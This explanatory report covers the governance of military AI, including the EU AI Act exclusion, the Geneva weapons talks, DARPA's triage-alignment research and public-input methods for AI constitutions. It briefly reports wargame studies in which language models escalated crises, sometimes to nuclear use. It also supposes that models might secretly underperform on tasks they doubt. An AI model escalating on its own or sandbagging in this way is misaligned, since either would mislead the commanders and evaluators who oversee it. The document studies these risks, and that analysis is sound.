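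The demonstrator is a real result, but there is no evidence that it changed any requirement for the aircraft. Fraunhofer FKIE's *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence* explains that Airbus also gave the work to FKIE, which co-founded the forum, and to a second company. This arrangement is a weak basis for independent criticism. At the same meeting, someone said the Patriot air-defence system had used highly automated functions for 30 years without raising significant questions. The minutes record no objection, although Patriot batteries had shot down two allied aircraft in 2003.

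The forum was supposed to last as long as the programme. In June 2026 the French and German leaders agreed to drop the joint fighter after months of deadlock between Airbus and its French partner, Dassault (Rinke, 2026, *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*). A German official told AFP that the network linking aircraft and drones would continue (Space War, *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project*). Much of the AI would presumably be in that network, so the forum still has AI to discuss. But the latest minutes on its front page are from March 2023, and it may have stopped meeting.

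### Why the EU's AI law leaves out armed forces

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The French committee's 2025 opinion gives the two official reasons for this exclusion. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to the member states, and the legislators considered public international law, including the law of war, to be the proper framework for military systems.

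The committee approved of the exclusion but worried that the Act might still hold armies back, because many military tools begin as civilian research. A long, demanding law could leave Europe behind and its forces dependent on "other people's AI". The committee also warned that applying civilian rules to the armed forces' own AI programmes for personnel, finance and logistics could hamper operations.

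If an army buys software to rank targets, the EU AI Act gives the public no register to consult and no regulator to approach. When a city buys software to rank job applicants, by contrast, the Act's rules for high-risk systems require the supplier to enter it in a public EU database. A national regulator can also demand the software's documentation, and a rejected applicant can complain to that regulator.

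Members of national parliaments can still ask questions, but the process is slow. The French deputy Michèle Tabarot submitted her question in September 2025 and received the reply in March 2026. The ministry told her about its ethics committee, its AI agency and its diplomacy, but not how many AI systems the armed forces use or how often they fail, though she had asked mainly about international rules.

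Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, argues that no regulator in Europe would handle a dispute like Anthropic's, so a European company that refused a military use could rely only on its contract. The contrast with the United States is smaller than this suggests, because no AI regulator handled the American case either. Judges decided it under procurement law and the Constitution, and a European company could presumably go to court too.

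An enemy could learn a good deal from a public register of targeting software, so some exclusion is reasonable. But a government could give a security-cleared inspector the powers that the Act gives civilian regulators, and publish only totals and general findings. France already lets members of its ethics committee see classified information. Airbus found an EU checklist usable for a combat aircraft, but it used the checklist voluntarily and nobody could hold the company to its answers.

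### Declarations and summits

In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding statement that more than 50 governments have since endorsed. Much of it closely follows the American principles, including well-defined uses, steps against unintended bias and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Department settled this wording internally in 2020, and it has since become something like an international standard, though citizens of other countries had even less influence on it than Americans did.

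The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, are more open. The Netherlands hosted the first in February 2023 and South Korea hosted the second in 2024. Britain co-hosted the second, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024). Companies, academics and campaigners attend alongside ministers and can speak, but only governments endorse the closing documents.

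France cites the declaration and the summits as evidence that it takes part in international efforts. Both probably help officials agree on vocabulary, but neither gives outsiders a way to check whether a government has kept its promises.

### The decision in Geneva

The United Nations talks could produce binding law. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The Red Cross and civil society groups can attend the open sessions and make statements. Only the 128 member states decide, by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

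At a review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons within a year. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour of binding rules. The talks ended on 21 November with a weaker mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report and blames Russia. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both Russia and the United States.

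Reporters and lawyers disagree about how much this achieved. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) describes it as opening a path to an agreement, while Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) emphasises that diplomats could not agree to negotiate a binding ban. Both are right, because after 13 years of discussion governments now have to draft something, but the countries that were reluctant to accept a treaty can veto any sentence of it.

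The consensus rule favours states that build autonomous weapons over states that fear them, even though it gives a small country the same veto as the United States. A veto can only block a rule, and countries that expect to be attacked usually want a rule. Without an agreement, the states that build the weapons can continue. More than 60 members of the United Nations do not belong to the convention and can at most observe.

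The General Assembly is fairer in this respect, because every UN member has a vote there and a majority is enough. In 2023 it asked the Secretary-General to collect views on autonomous weapons, and the United Nations' *Systèmes d’armes létaux autonomes* (2024) summarises what states submitted. The Assembly also invited submissions from the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry. Its resolutions are not binding, though. Supporters of a ban could write a treaty of their own, as governments did in 1997 with anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and would probably stay out of this one too.

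Countries that could be attacked with autonomous weapons do not all want the same thing. Russia attacks Ukraine with drones every day, and Ukraine builds autonomous drones to defend itself, so its diplomats have to weigh protection from such weapons against the freedom to use them. People who live near a likely target may weigh the two differently, but at the Geneva talks they have to rely on their government or a campaign group to speak for them.

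## Military experiments in aligning AI decisions with chosen people

An ethics committee can advise a ministry on its rules, but it can't be consulted while software chooses between two wounded soldiers. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious research for the Department, is trying to make software choose as particular people would. Its announcement of the programme, In the Moment, gave the example of two seasoned military leaders who make different decisions in the same situation (DARPA, 2022). In such cases, there may be no single right answer for the software to learn. The agency announced its research teams in June 2023 in *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (DARPA, 2023).

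The main test case is triage, in which medics who cannot treat everyone at once decide whom to help first. In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek (2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate such a decision to an algorithm. Engineers usually try to earn trust by reducing errors. DARPA wants to know whether people also delegate more readily to software whose decisions reflect their values and attitude to risk.

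The programme's second phase began in April 2025. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, one of the contractors, describes this phase as working towards "human-off-the-loop delegation", in which AI does more than advise and nobody checks each decision. The phase also extends the research to defending computer networks.

The programme could save lives. DARPA's *HR0011SB20254-10 Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) points out that novices often face complex decisions on the battlefield when no leader or expert is available. If a young soldier is alone with twenty casualties, software that makes the same decisions as an experienced medic could save some of them.

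### From a medic's answers to a machine's choices

Researchers first decide which attributes to copy, meaning tendencies that shape an expert's decisions apart from skill. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) uses "volume of life", the priority a medic gives to saving the most people, and "quality of life", a preference for patients who are likely to recover good function. There is no agreed list of attributes, and DARPA wrote "We need to understand what to align to" more than two years after the teams started.

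The next step is to measure the attributes in people, who take psychological tests and decide a series of hard cases, each designed to bring out one attribute. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 cases per person in each scenario. They used about 12 per attribute in one study and six per scenario in a later one, and statistically smoothed the answers into a curve. The curve shows both a person's overall tendency and how much their decisions vary, but six answers are a small basis for estimating it.

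The software then decides the same cases, and researchers compare the two patterns with a measure called the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For patterns P and Q, with M as their average, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

where D is larger the worse M predicts the pattern in question. In a simple version with two possible answers, take a medic who chooses to save the larger group in eight cases out of ten. A model that also does so in eight has a divergence of 0. A model that does so in only two has a divergence of about 0.28, on a scale where 1 means that the patterns do not overlap at all.

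This measure can miss disagreements because it compares overall patterns and ignores which answer belongs to which case. The medic and the model could each save the larger group in eight of ten cases, which would count as a perfect match, and still disagree on four of the ten.

Researchers can steer a language model towards a profile by telling it what to value. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) did this in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, using a written description of each attribute. They asked for five answers with the profile they wanted and five with its opposite, then counted each answer from the opposite profile as a vote against the option given.

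In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) use the model only to rate the options. Given five similar examples, it rates each option on each attribute from 0 to 1, and a simple calculation then picks the option nearest to the target profile. Adams and colleagues tested the method on moral questions from the internet and on ratings of chatbot answers, and Kitware also used it for triage in DARPA's programme. A reviewer can inspect the ratings to see why the software chose one patient over another.

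### An invented case: three casualties and one road

Rockets have hit a road, and a medic has time to treat the casualties on only one side of it. A sergeant from the medic's unit lies on the near side, and two soldiers from an allied army lie on the far side. All three have the same wound, and each has a 50 per cent chance of surviving without treatment and an 80 per cent chance with it. On average, 1.8 of them will survive if the medic treats the sergeant, and 2.1 if the medic treats the two soldiers.

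The software can imitate either of two experienced medics, Ruiz and Holt. It rates both options on two attributes and compares the ratings with each medic's profile.

| | Saving the most lives | Favouring one's own unit |
|---|---|---|
| Option: treat the sergeant | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Option: treat the two allies | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Profile: Ruiz | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Profile: Holt | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Ruiz's profile is at a distance of 0.14 from treating the allies and 0.85 from treating the sergeant, so the software chooses to cross the road to the allies. Holt's profile is 0.14 from treating the sergeant and 0.72 from treating the allies, so the software chooses to stay with the sergeant. It matches both medics equally well, but over a hundred incidents like this one, about 30 more people would die if it imitated Holt instead of Ruiz.

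Holt's choice is also legally doubtful. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment, and being in the medic's unit is not a medical reason.

### How well the steering works

Hu and colleagues published the programme's first triage test set, with 62 scenarios covering six attributes, including moral desert, the idea that people who behaved well should get help first. In *ALIGN*, Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) used the same set to test newer models. In one scenario, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the theft, and the thief's injuries are worse. An unsteered model treated the thief first. After the researchers told it to value moral desert, it treated the other person, who it said had more "moral merit".

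In *DecisionFlow*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found "frequent alignment errors" in the original set, corrected them and expanded the set to 200 cases. In their method, a model lists the relevant facts and constraints, weighs them and calculates a score for each option.

| Test | Model | Match before steering | Match after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 62 scenarios, 2024 | Llama 2 13B | 50% | 85% |
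| Original 62 scenarios, 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 49% | 74% |
| Expanded set of 200 cases, 2025 | GPT-4o | 55% | 79% |

The starting scores are near 50 per cent because an unsteered model gives the same answer whichever person it is supposed to imitate. Each case has one answer that suits people high in an attribute and another that suits people low in it, so the model is right about half the time.

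Steering clearly changes what these models choose, but it fails in some cases that can't be seen in the averages. GPT-4o matched 90.5 per cent of the "high" profiles but only 68 per cent of the "low" ones, so it was harder to steer towards imitating someone who cares little about fairness or moral desert than someone who cares a lot. Steering made one early model, Falcon 7B, worse at matching high profiles. Some attributes also have very few test cases. Only three of the original 62 scenarios test whether a medic sticks to protocol.

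Whoever wrote each scenario in the original set also chose its right answers, and at least one other researcher checked them. A high score therefore means that a model understood what the researchers meant by "fairness", but it does not show that the model would decide as any actual medic would.

Aligning AI decisions with chosen people may not require the newest language models. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-5 and GPT-4 with an older kind of program that looks up similar past cases. Each chose insurance plans for invented customers who ranged from reckless to cautious. The older program did about as well as the language models, and slightly better for the customer whose attitude to risk fell in between.

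Evidence from civilian medicine suggests that stating priorities openly matters. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) examines an emergency triage tool that gave unsafe advice by default. Much of the problem arose because nobody had specified how much worse it is to send a sick patient home than to call in a healthy one. Plain-language instructions about that trade-off moved capable models towards the priorities the researchers had set. This is the best argument for DARPA's approach, since a model given no explicit priorities still makes trade-offs, and these may suit nobody.

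### Would medics hand over the decision?

The first experiments with people were discouraging. Cohn and colleagues began with ten participants, some without medical training, who differed in recognisable ways. They then tested 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, who judged the decisions of anonymous decision-makers without knowing whether these were people or software. How closely a decision-maker matched a participant's profile did not significantly predict trust for either of the two attributes.

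For a third study, the researchers shortened the scenarios, added a score for the severity of each injury and showed participants the options that the software had rejected. A closer match now predicted trust and delegation for "volume of life", but only when the researchers recalculated the results with a scoring method they had developed after seeing them. The results for "quality of life" remained weak. The new scoring method may well be better, but it needs a test on new participants.

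The strongest results come from the programme's evaluation team. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii, and analysed results from 64. The team measured four attributes:

- merit focus, which is giving priority according to a patient's moral responsibility for what happened
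- affiliation focus, which is giving priority to patients connected to one's own unit
- personal safety, which is how far medics put their own safety first
- search or stay, which is whether medics look for more casualties or keep treating those they have

When participants had to choose between software aligned with them and an unaligned version, they chose the aligned one 85 per cent of the time. This matched the programme's second-phase target, which Kitware says was raised from 60 per cent. Participants' answers to the written cases also predicted how they behaved in a more realistic virtual-reality exercise, which is good evidence that the profiles reflect something real about how they make decisions.

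The correlation between alignment and trust was much weaker, at about 0.22, so alignment accounted for only around 5 per cent of the variation in trust ratings. The two findings are compatible because a medic can prefer one program to another without trusting either very much. The forced choice also did not let participants keep the decision for themselves, which is the important option for a commander considering whether to remove the human check.

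British medics took part in similar trials at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. According to Dstl, the British defence laboratory, participants learned only afterwards that they had been judging AI. Its announcement, *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, gives no results.

*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with 263 civilians who had no medical training. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when the AI made the same triage choice as the participant. The participants had no medical expertise for the AI to share, so they trusted it more because it agreed with them. The medics in the other experiments may have done the same.

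### Hard missions and misread orders

Another DARPA programme, ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), focuses on the mission instead of the person. It aims to develop benchmarks that measure how ethically difficult a planned use of an autonomous system is and how ready the system is to handle it. DARPA chose the Department's 2022 Pathway to guide these benchmarks.

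A drone that hunts rocket launchers in an empty desert has a fairly easy mission in this sense. The mission is much harder if the launchers are parked beside apartment buildings and the enemy is jamming the radio link, so a drone may be ready for the first mission but not the second. A good scale of difficulty would show testers where to concentrate. But somebody has to decide how much difficulty nearby civilians add, and a precise score could make that moral judgement look like a measurement.

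A system can also fail by misunderstanding what its commander wants. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a test for this. A panel of military operators writes realistic orders and records exactly what each one is supposed to mean. The AI agent receives every order twice, once in normal conditions and once after a hostile team has added false reports or faked sensor data. Evaluators then judge from the agent's actions, and from its written reasoning where they have it, how far its reading was from the intended one. They give each order a distance d between 0 and 1, and the score for N orders is

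score = 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N) / N

A score of 1.0 means the agent read every order as intended, and 0.0 means it read none as intended. The agency that buys the system sets the pass mark.

If a launcher sits on a bridge that a brigade needs to cross, and the panel has written down that the bridge must survive, an agent that fires on the launcher has misread the order. An ordinary target-recognition test would not reveal this mistake.

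Averaging the score across orders can hide a serious error. An agent that reads 19 orders perfectly but mistakes a ceasefire order for permission to attack would score 0.95, so a buyer should also list the orders that an agent must never get wrong. The score is still a proposal, and it needs calibration and a fair way to measure the distance between two meanings.

### General-purpose models in a crisis

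Language models have tendencies before anyone steers them. To look for these, Rivera and colleagues had models run eight invented countries in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). All five models tested escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons.

Those models are now long out of date, but Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) gives little reason to think the problem has gone away. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in nuclear crises. None ever chose to accommodate the opponent or withdraw, and threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. Simulations like these are poor forecasts of a real war, because nobody can die in them and the designer decides which moves are possible, but they are better evidence that a model's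 default behaviour can differ sharply from what a particular president or general would want.

*WARBENCH* (2026) describes a benchmark that compares models' military decisions with the views of legal experts. Specialists in military law wrote a checklist for each scenario, and three other language models use the checklists to mark the answers. The experts make the difficult legal judgements, and the marking models only check details such as whether the force used is within set limits. But some items require only that the answer mention a constraint, so a model can satisfy them and still recommend something that violates it.

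Test scores could also understate a model's abilities if the model did worse work, without disclosing it, on tasks it had ethical doubts about.

### Who counts as a trusted human

DARPA has changed its idea of whose decisions AI should align with. Defence Connect's *DARPA assesses algorithmic decision-making for defence operations* reported that the original plan was to record how a group of trusted people made decisions and see where the software fell within their range. The programme's current page, DARPA's *In the Moment*, refers to "groups or individual humans". In the recent American and British trials, participants judged some software that was aligned with their own profiles and some that was not. The original plan required somebody to decide who deserved trust, which the trials avoided by using each participant's own profile as the standard.

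The experiments also did not test how good the participants' judgement was. McVay and colleagues describe their participants by unit and occupation, and 52 of the 75 were combat medics. This shows that they were qualified, but the team does not report how their patients had fared. For related research, DARPA told bidders that it preferred warfighters but would accept comparable civilians if military recruitment was difficult. Recruiting this way is reasonable for an experiment on trust, but it would be a careless way to choose whose priorities a deployed system should follow.

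The choice of whose decisions an AI system copies would matter a great deal. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) reports how 25 physicians decided 50 medical cases. As a group they gave more weight to patients' autonomy than to justice or avoiding harm, but individual physicians weighed these values differently. A hospital or an army would therefore get a different system depending on whom it chose to copy.

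A few people also chose the attributes. Cohn and colleagues chose three for their first study in consultation with a retired Army doctor who had been a NATO force surgeon. Hu and colleagues drew theirs from earlier research and interviews with triage experts. If nobody thinks to measure how a medic treats enemy prisoners, for example, the software can match her profile perfectly and still produce decisions about prisoners that she would find appalling.

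Supporters can reply that the programme covers cases where competent experts disagree. Somebody's priorities have to settle those cases, and an experienced medic has a better claim to set them than the company that trained the model. This argument is convincing when every option is acceptable. It fails for attributes such as affiliation focus, a preference for one's own unit that both the American and British trials measured, because acting on a strong preference of this kind can break the law. Commanders should know if their medics have this preference, so measuring it is useful, but software should not reproduce it.

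Cohn and colleagues recognise much of this and warn that personalised software could amplify a medic's biases, for instance by giving severely disabled patients lower priority. They want military doctrine and ethical rules to limit the software. It should first discard every option that the law or medical protocol forbids, then use the medic's profile only to choose among the rest. In the case of the three casualties, its decision would then be to cross the road for Holt as well as for Ruiz.

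A close match in values also does not show that the software has its facts right. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a decision to delegate should weigh an AI system's values, its accuracy and the range of actions open to it. Software that shares a medic's priorities perfectly but misses internal bleeding is a worse choice than software with slightly different priorities and better diagnoses. Trusting a system with every kind of problem would require a near-perfect match in values and complete confidence in its knowledge.

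Cohn and colleagues think their method could extend to command and control and to rules of engagement. That would be a much bigger step than the move to computer networks. In triage, every option is an attempt to help someone, and the wounded rarely try to deceive the medic. In targeting, the enemy will try to fool the software, and mistakes may harm civilians who never agreed to trust anyone involved. The chain of command also matters more in targeting. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, define alignment for combat systems as consistency with the goals, ethical limits and rules of engagement that commanders set, which leaves little room for an operator's personal profile. They concede that deciding what counts as aligned enough is "partly a normative judgment".

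The wounded have the most at stake in triage, but the researchers in these experiments did not ask them whose priorities the software should follow. DARPA's programme includes specialists in philosophy, law and policy, who can raise the interests of patients but do not represent them. The Department could at least ask its own soldiers, since any of them might one day be wounded and need triage.

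## Methods for aligning AI with public input and whether defence could use them

While DARPA's researchers tried to match software to individual medics, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit in San Francisco, tried in 2023 to match a chatbot to the American public, using a method they called Collective Constitutional AI. The experiment was unrelated to defence, but *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes it in enough detail to show where public input enters a model and where some of it is lost.

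### From a thousand Americans to a trained model

Anthropic was already training its Claude models on a "constitution", then a list of written principles. A model drafts answers, revises them to fit the principles and learns from the revisions. An AI model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and these choices supply the reward for further training. Because the principles are in plain English, people with no technical background can write them. The 2023 experiment used the same training process with a different list of principles.

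A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and geography. The researchers could not balance the sample by race because the company's tools did not track it. They screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family and friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

The invitation asked people to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Participants used Polis, an open-source platform on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples. Participants normally had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They contributed 1,127 statements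 and cast 38,252 votes.

Moderation cut the statements to 275. Most of those the researchers removed were repetitive, offensive or unintelligible, but they also removed some opinions about how AI should behave because a constitution could not put them into effect, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity.

The researchers then ranked the statements by how widely groups with different opinions supported them. To decide how many to keep, they counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and took the highest-ranked public statements until they also had 95. This made the two lists easier to compare, but nobody had asked the participants how many rules a model should have. Finally, they merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

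"Collective Constitutional AI" compares a model trained on a constitution drawn from public input with one trained on Anthropic's constitution, with everything else kept the same. About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
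|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Social bias, nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |
| "Was the moon landing faked?" | Explained the evidence that it was real | Refused to answer |

On questions from opinion polls, the public model's answers resembled those of Americans slightly less, by two or three percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because participants wanted impartiality, so the model more often gave no opinion. A model that follows the public's rules can therefore sound less like the public. This may not be a fault, since people may want a machine to be more careful than they are.

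The experiment had two limits that would matter greatly in defence. The researchers had no direct measure of whether a model obeyed its constitution, and they did not ask participants what the model should do when two principles conflict. "Protect civilians" and "protect our own troops" would probably both win a vote easily, but the designers of a targeting system need to know which takes priority and by how much.

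### Scoring rules across groups

Polis ranks statements by a score that The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* defines. The software sorts participants into groups that vote alike. For each group it takes the number who agreed (a) and the number who voted (v), adds 1 to the first and 2 to the second, and divides. It then multiplies the results for all the groups:

score = (a₁ + 1)/(v₁ + 2) × (a₂ + 1)/(v₂ + 2) × …

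The added numbers give a group that has not yet voted a value of one half and prevent division by zero.

Suppose 100 civilians and 50 service members vote on two rules for an armed drone that loses its radio link. Rule A requires the drone to return to base at once. Rule B lets it first finish an attack that its operator has already approved.

| | Civilians in favour | Service members in favour | Total in favour | Score |
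|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 80 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 100 of 150 | 81/102 × 21/52 = 0.32 |
| Rule B | 65 of 100 | 32 of 50 | 97 of 150 | 66/102 × 33/52 = 0.41 |

Rule B wins, although rule A has three more supporters in total, because most service members do not support A. The formula is meant to stop a large group from simply outvoting a small one. There is a reasonable case for that here, since service members would have to fight under the rule.

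The formula also gives members of the smaller group more influence. One more service member in favour of rule A would raise its score almost four times as much as one more civilian. Active-duty troops are well under 1 per cent of American adults, so whoever decides to treat them as a separate group gives them considerable power.

A different grouping can reverse the result without anyone changing a vote. Suppose the organisers instead divide the same 150 people into two regions of 75. Rule A has 50 supporters in each region, and rule B has 49 in one and 48 in the other. Rule A now scores 0.44 and rule B still scores 0.41. Polis limits the organisers' freedom to choose the groups by finding them in the votes, but The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the score can vary significantly with the groups the software finds.

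In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) object to relying on any single grouping and show that multiplying the groups' levels of support can favour lopsided support. If 70 per cent of a population are in one group and 30 per cent in the other, a statement that 60 per cent of everyone supports scores 0.36 when support is even. It scores 0.43 when the whole smaller group supports it but only 43 per cent of the larger group does. Remesh, a similar platform, avoids this by using the lowest level of support in any group. By that method, rule B would beat rule A by 64 per cent to 40.

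Their own remedy is to divide people many times, once for each of the other statements in the vote, separating those who approved of that statement from those who did not. The score is the average across these divisions, so it depends less on one choice of groups. In their tests it was also much less sensitive to missing votes, which is useful because most participants vote on only some statements.

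*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the principles most participants choose also govern those who disagreed with them, and none of these formulas removes that problem. A chatbot user who disagrees can often switch to another product, but a soldier can't choose another army's software.

### Public input in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained their rankings, rather than voting on rules. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models, and its rankings agreed with those of participants about 80 per cent of the time.

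People find it easier to judge an answer than an abstract principle, so this method probably produces better-informed opinions. But the 80 per cent figure depends partly on how the reasoning model interpreted the rules. OpenAI also chose the prompts and decided which changes to adopt, accepting some, deferring others and rejecting a few. It did not check its final proposals with the participants. It was less willing to change the rules near the top of its hierarchy, which matter most, so the public had least influence over them.

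Other researchers have worked on who gives the feedback. Companies often train models on ratings from whoever signs up to provide them. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, instead drew a panel of 145 from an existing pool of raters, using a lottery like those that select citizens' assemblies. The panel matched US adults on seven characteristics, including age, religion and education. They trained small models on the panel's ratings alone and tested them against the public constitution from 2023. These models came first under all six ranking methods, ahead of models trained on everyone's ratings. However, some of the panel lived outside the United States, so it matched US statistics without necessarily consisting of US citizens.

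*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) focuses on disagreement, proposing a constitution for a national AI model, with Denmark as the example, in which each provision has one of three labels. "Settled" provisions have broad agreement. "Contested" provisions include a minority version with the same standing as the main text. "Underdetermined" provisions leave the matter open until the model is in use, for instance where the laws of two countries conflict. On a contested point, a model might present several views, follow the main version by default or leave the decision to a human.

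They also ask organisers to be honest about how much power participants have. On a well-known scale from 1969, asking for opinions with no duty to act on them counts as "tokenism". OpenAI's exercise and the Department's 2019 listening sessions both fall into that category.

Governments have begun to build tools of this kind. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, notes that the Dutch infrastructure and interior ministries have been developing a Dutch version since 2023 and have several pilots running. Officials who receive thousands of comments will be tempted to have a language model summarise them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) cites earlier findings that such summaries can over-represent the majority. It also presents a test, built with 7,500 American participants, of how well summaries reflect individual views. In a consultation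 on weapons, a summary might be most likely to omit comments from the few people who have lived through an air strike.

### Who wrote Claude's constitution

Anthropic published its current constitution in January 2026 but did not write it using the method it had tested in 2023. In its acknowledgements, *Claude's Constitution* names Amanda Askell as the primary author and credits Joe Carlsmith with significant parts of many sections. Both worked with colleagues at the company, and several Claude models commented on drafts and wrote some first-draft text. It also thanks 17 outside commenters by name, including the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, the philosopher Will MacAskill and the Catholic bishop Paul Tighe.

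This input came from experts. In its announcement, Anthropic said it would probably keep consulting specialists in law, philosophy, theology and psychology, and it did not mention a public vote. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, criticises the company for proving public participation feasible and then ignoring the evidence. That may be slightly too harsh, since three of the researchers behind the 2023 experiment were among the staff who commented on the new text, although the text does not mention their experiment.

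The new format would also make a public vote harder. The old constitution was a list of separate principles that people could vote on individually. The new one runs to 79 pages and explains the reasons for its rules, because Anthropic thinks models apply principles better in unfamiliar situations when they understand the purpose. Voters could still choose the priorities, but voting on the whole argument line by line would be impractical.

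Anthropic wrote the constitution for its "mainline, general-access Claude models" and says that some specialised models do not fully fit it. The company told Time magazine that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution", so some may be. Abiri goes slightly further than this evidence in concluding that the constitution does not govern the models Anthropic supplies to the Department. Either way, the public cannot tell from the constitution how a military version of Claude would behave.

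Training may restrict a model more than its contract does. *We're Talking About Terms of Use, But the Issue is Embedded Judgment* (2026) argues that military buyers should ask which constitution shaped a model before they install it throughout the armed forces. The University of Oxford published a commentary arguing that Claude's use for targeting in Iran shows that its constitution needs strong human rights safeguards. Such safeguards would help only if Anthropic also applied the constitution to the models that armed forces use.

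Abiri argues more broadly that openness does not give a company authority. Publishing the rules lets people criticise them, but it does not make the company answerable to anyone they affect. The argument that somebody has to write the rules, and that Anthropic at least did so carefully and in public, is persuasive for a commercial chatbot. It is less persuasive for decisions about force, where a country already has institutions with a better claim to decide.

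### What opinion surveys can measure

A survey is the cheapest way for a defence ministry to learn what the public thinks. It requires no model training, so officials could run one long before they choose a model. AI companies already run large surveys. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) mentions that the company asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. But the users of one product are not a representative sample of any country, and what people want from a personal assistant reveals little about what they would accept in a weapon.

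The wording of a question about military AI could easily decide the answer. One survey might ask, "Should the armed forces use machines that decide whom to kill?" Another might ask, "Should a warship be able to shoot down missiles automatically when its crew has no time to react?" Both questions concern autonomous weapons as the Department defines them. Someone could sensibly answer no to the first and yes to the second, and a newspaper could report either result as the public's view of autonomous weapons.

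A random sample of 1,000 American adults would include only about five people on active duty. To compare civilians with service members, as the formula for rules A and B does, researchers would need a separate and much larger sample of troops. They would also have to promise the troops confidentiality, because a soldier may hesitate to criticise a weapon that a superior supports.

### Five obstacles in defence

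**Secrecy.** A panel can't sensibly set a limit on a targeting system's error rate without knowing the current rate, which would also be useful to an enemy. The Department could vet panel members so that they can see classified information, as members of France's defence ethics committee are already allowed to. But vetting would exclude some people, perhaps including many with family abroad, and others would refuse it. Sana and colleagues could not make their panel larger than 145 people and still match the population, and vetting would shrink the pool further. Members also could not explain their reasons to anyone without a clearance.

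A better solution is to ask the public only about general rules. People don't need to know anything about a drone's sensors to discuss whether it may begin a new attack after losing contact. Inspectors with security clearances could then check whether particular weapons follow the rule. The public would have to trust the inspectors, but it would at least know what they were checking for.

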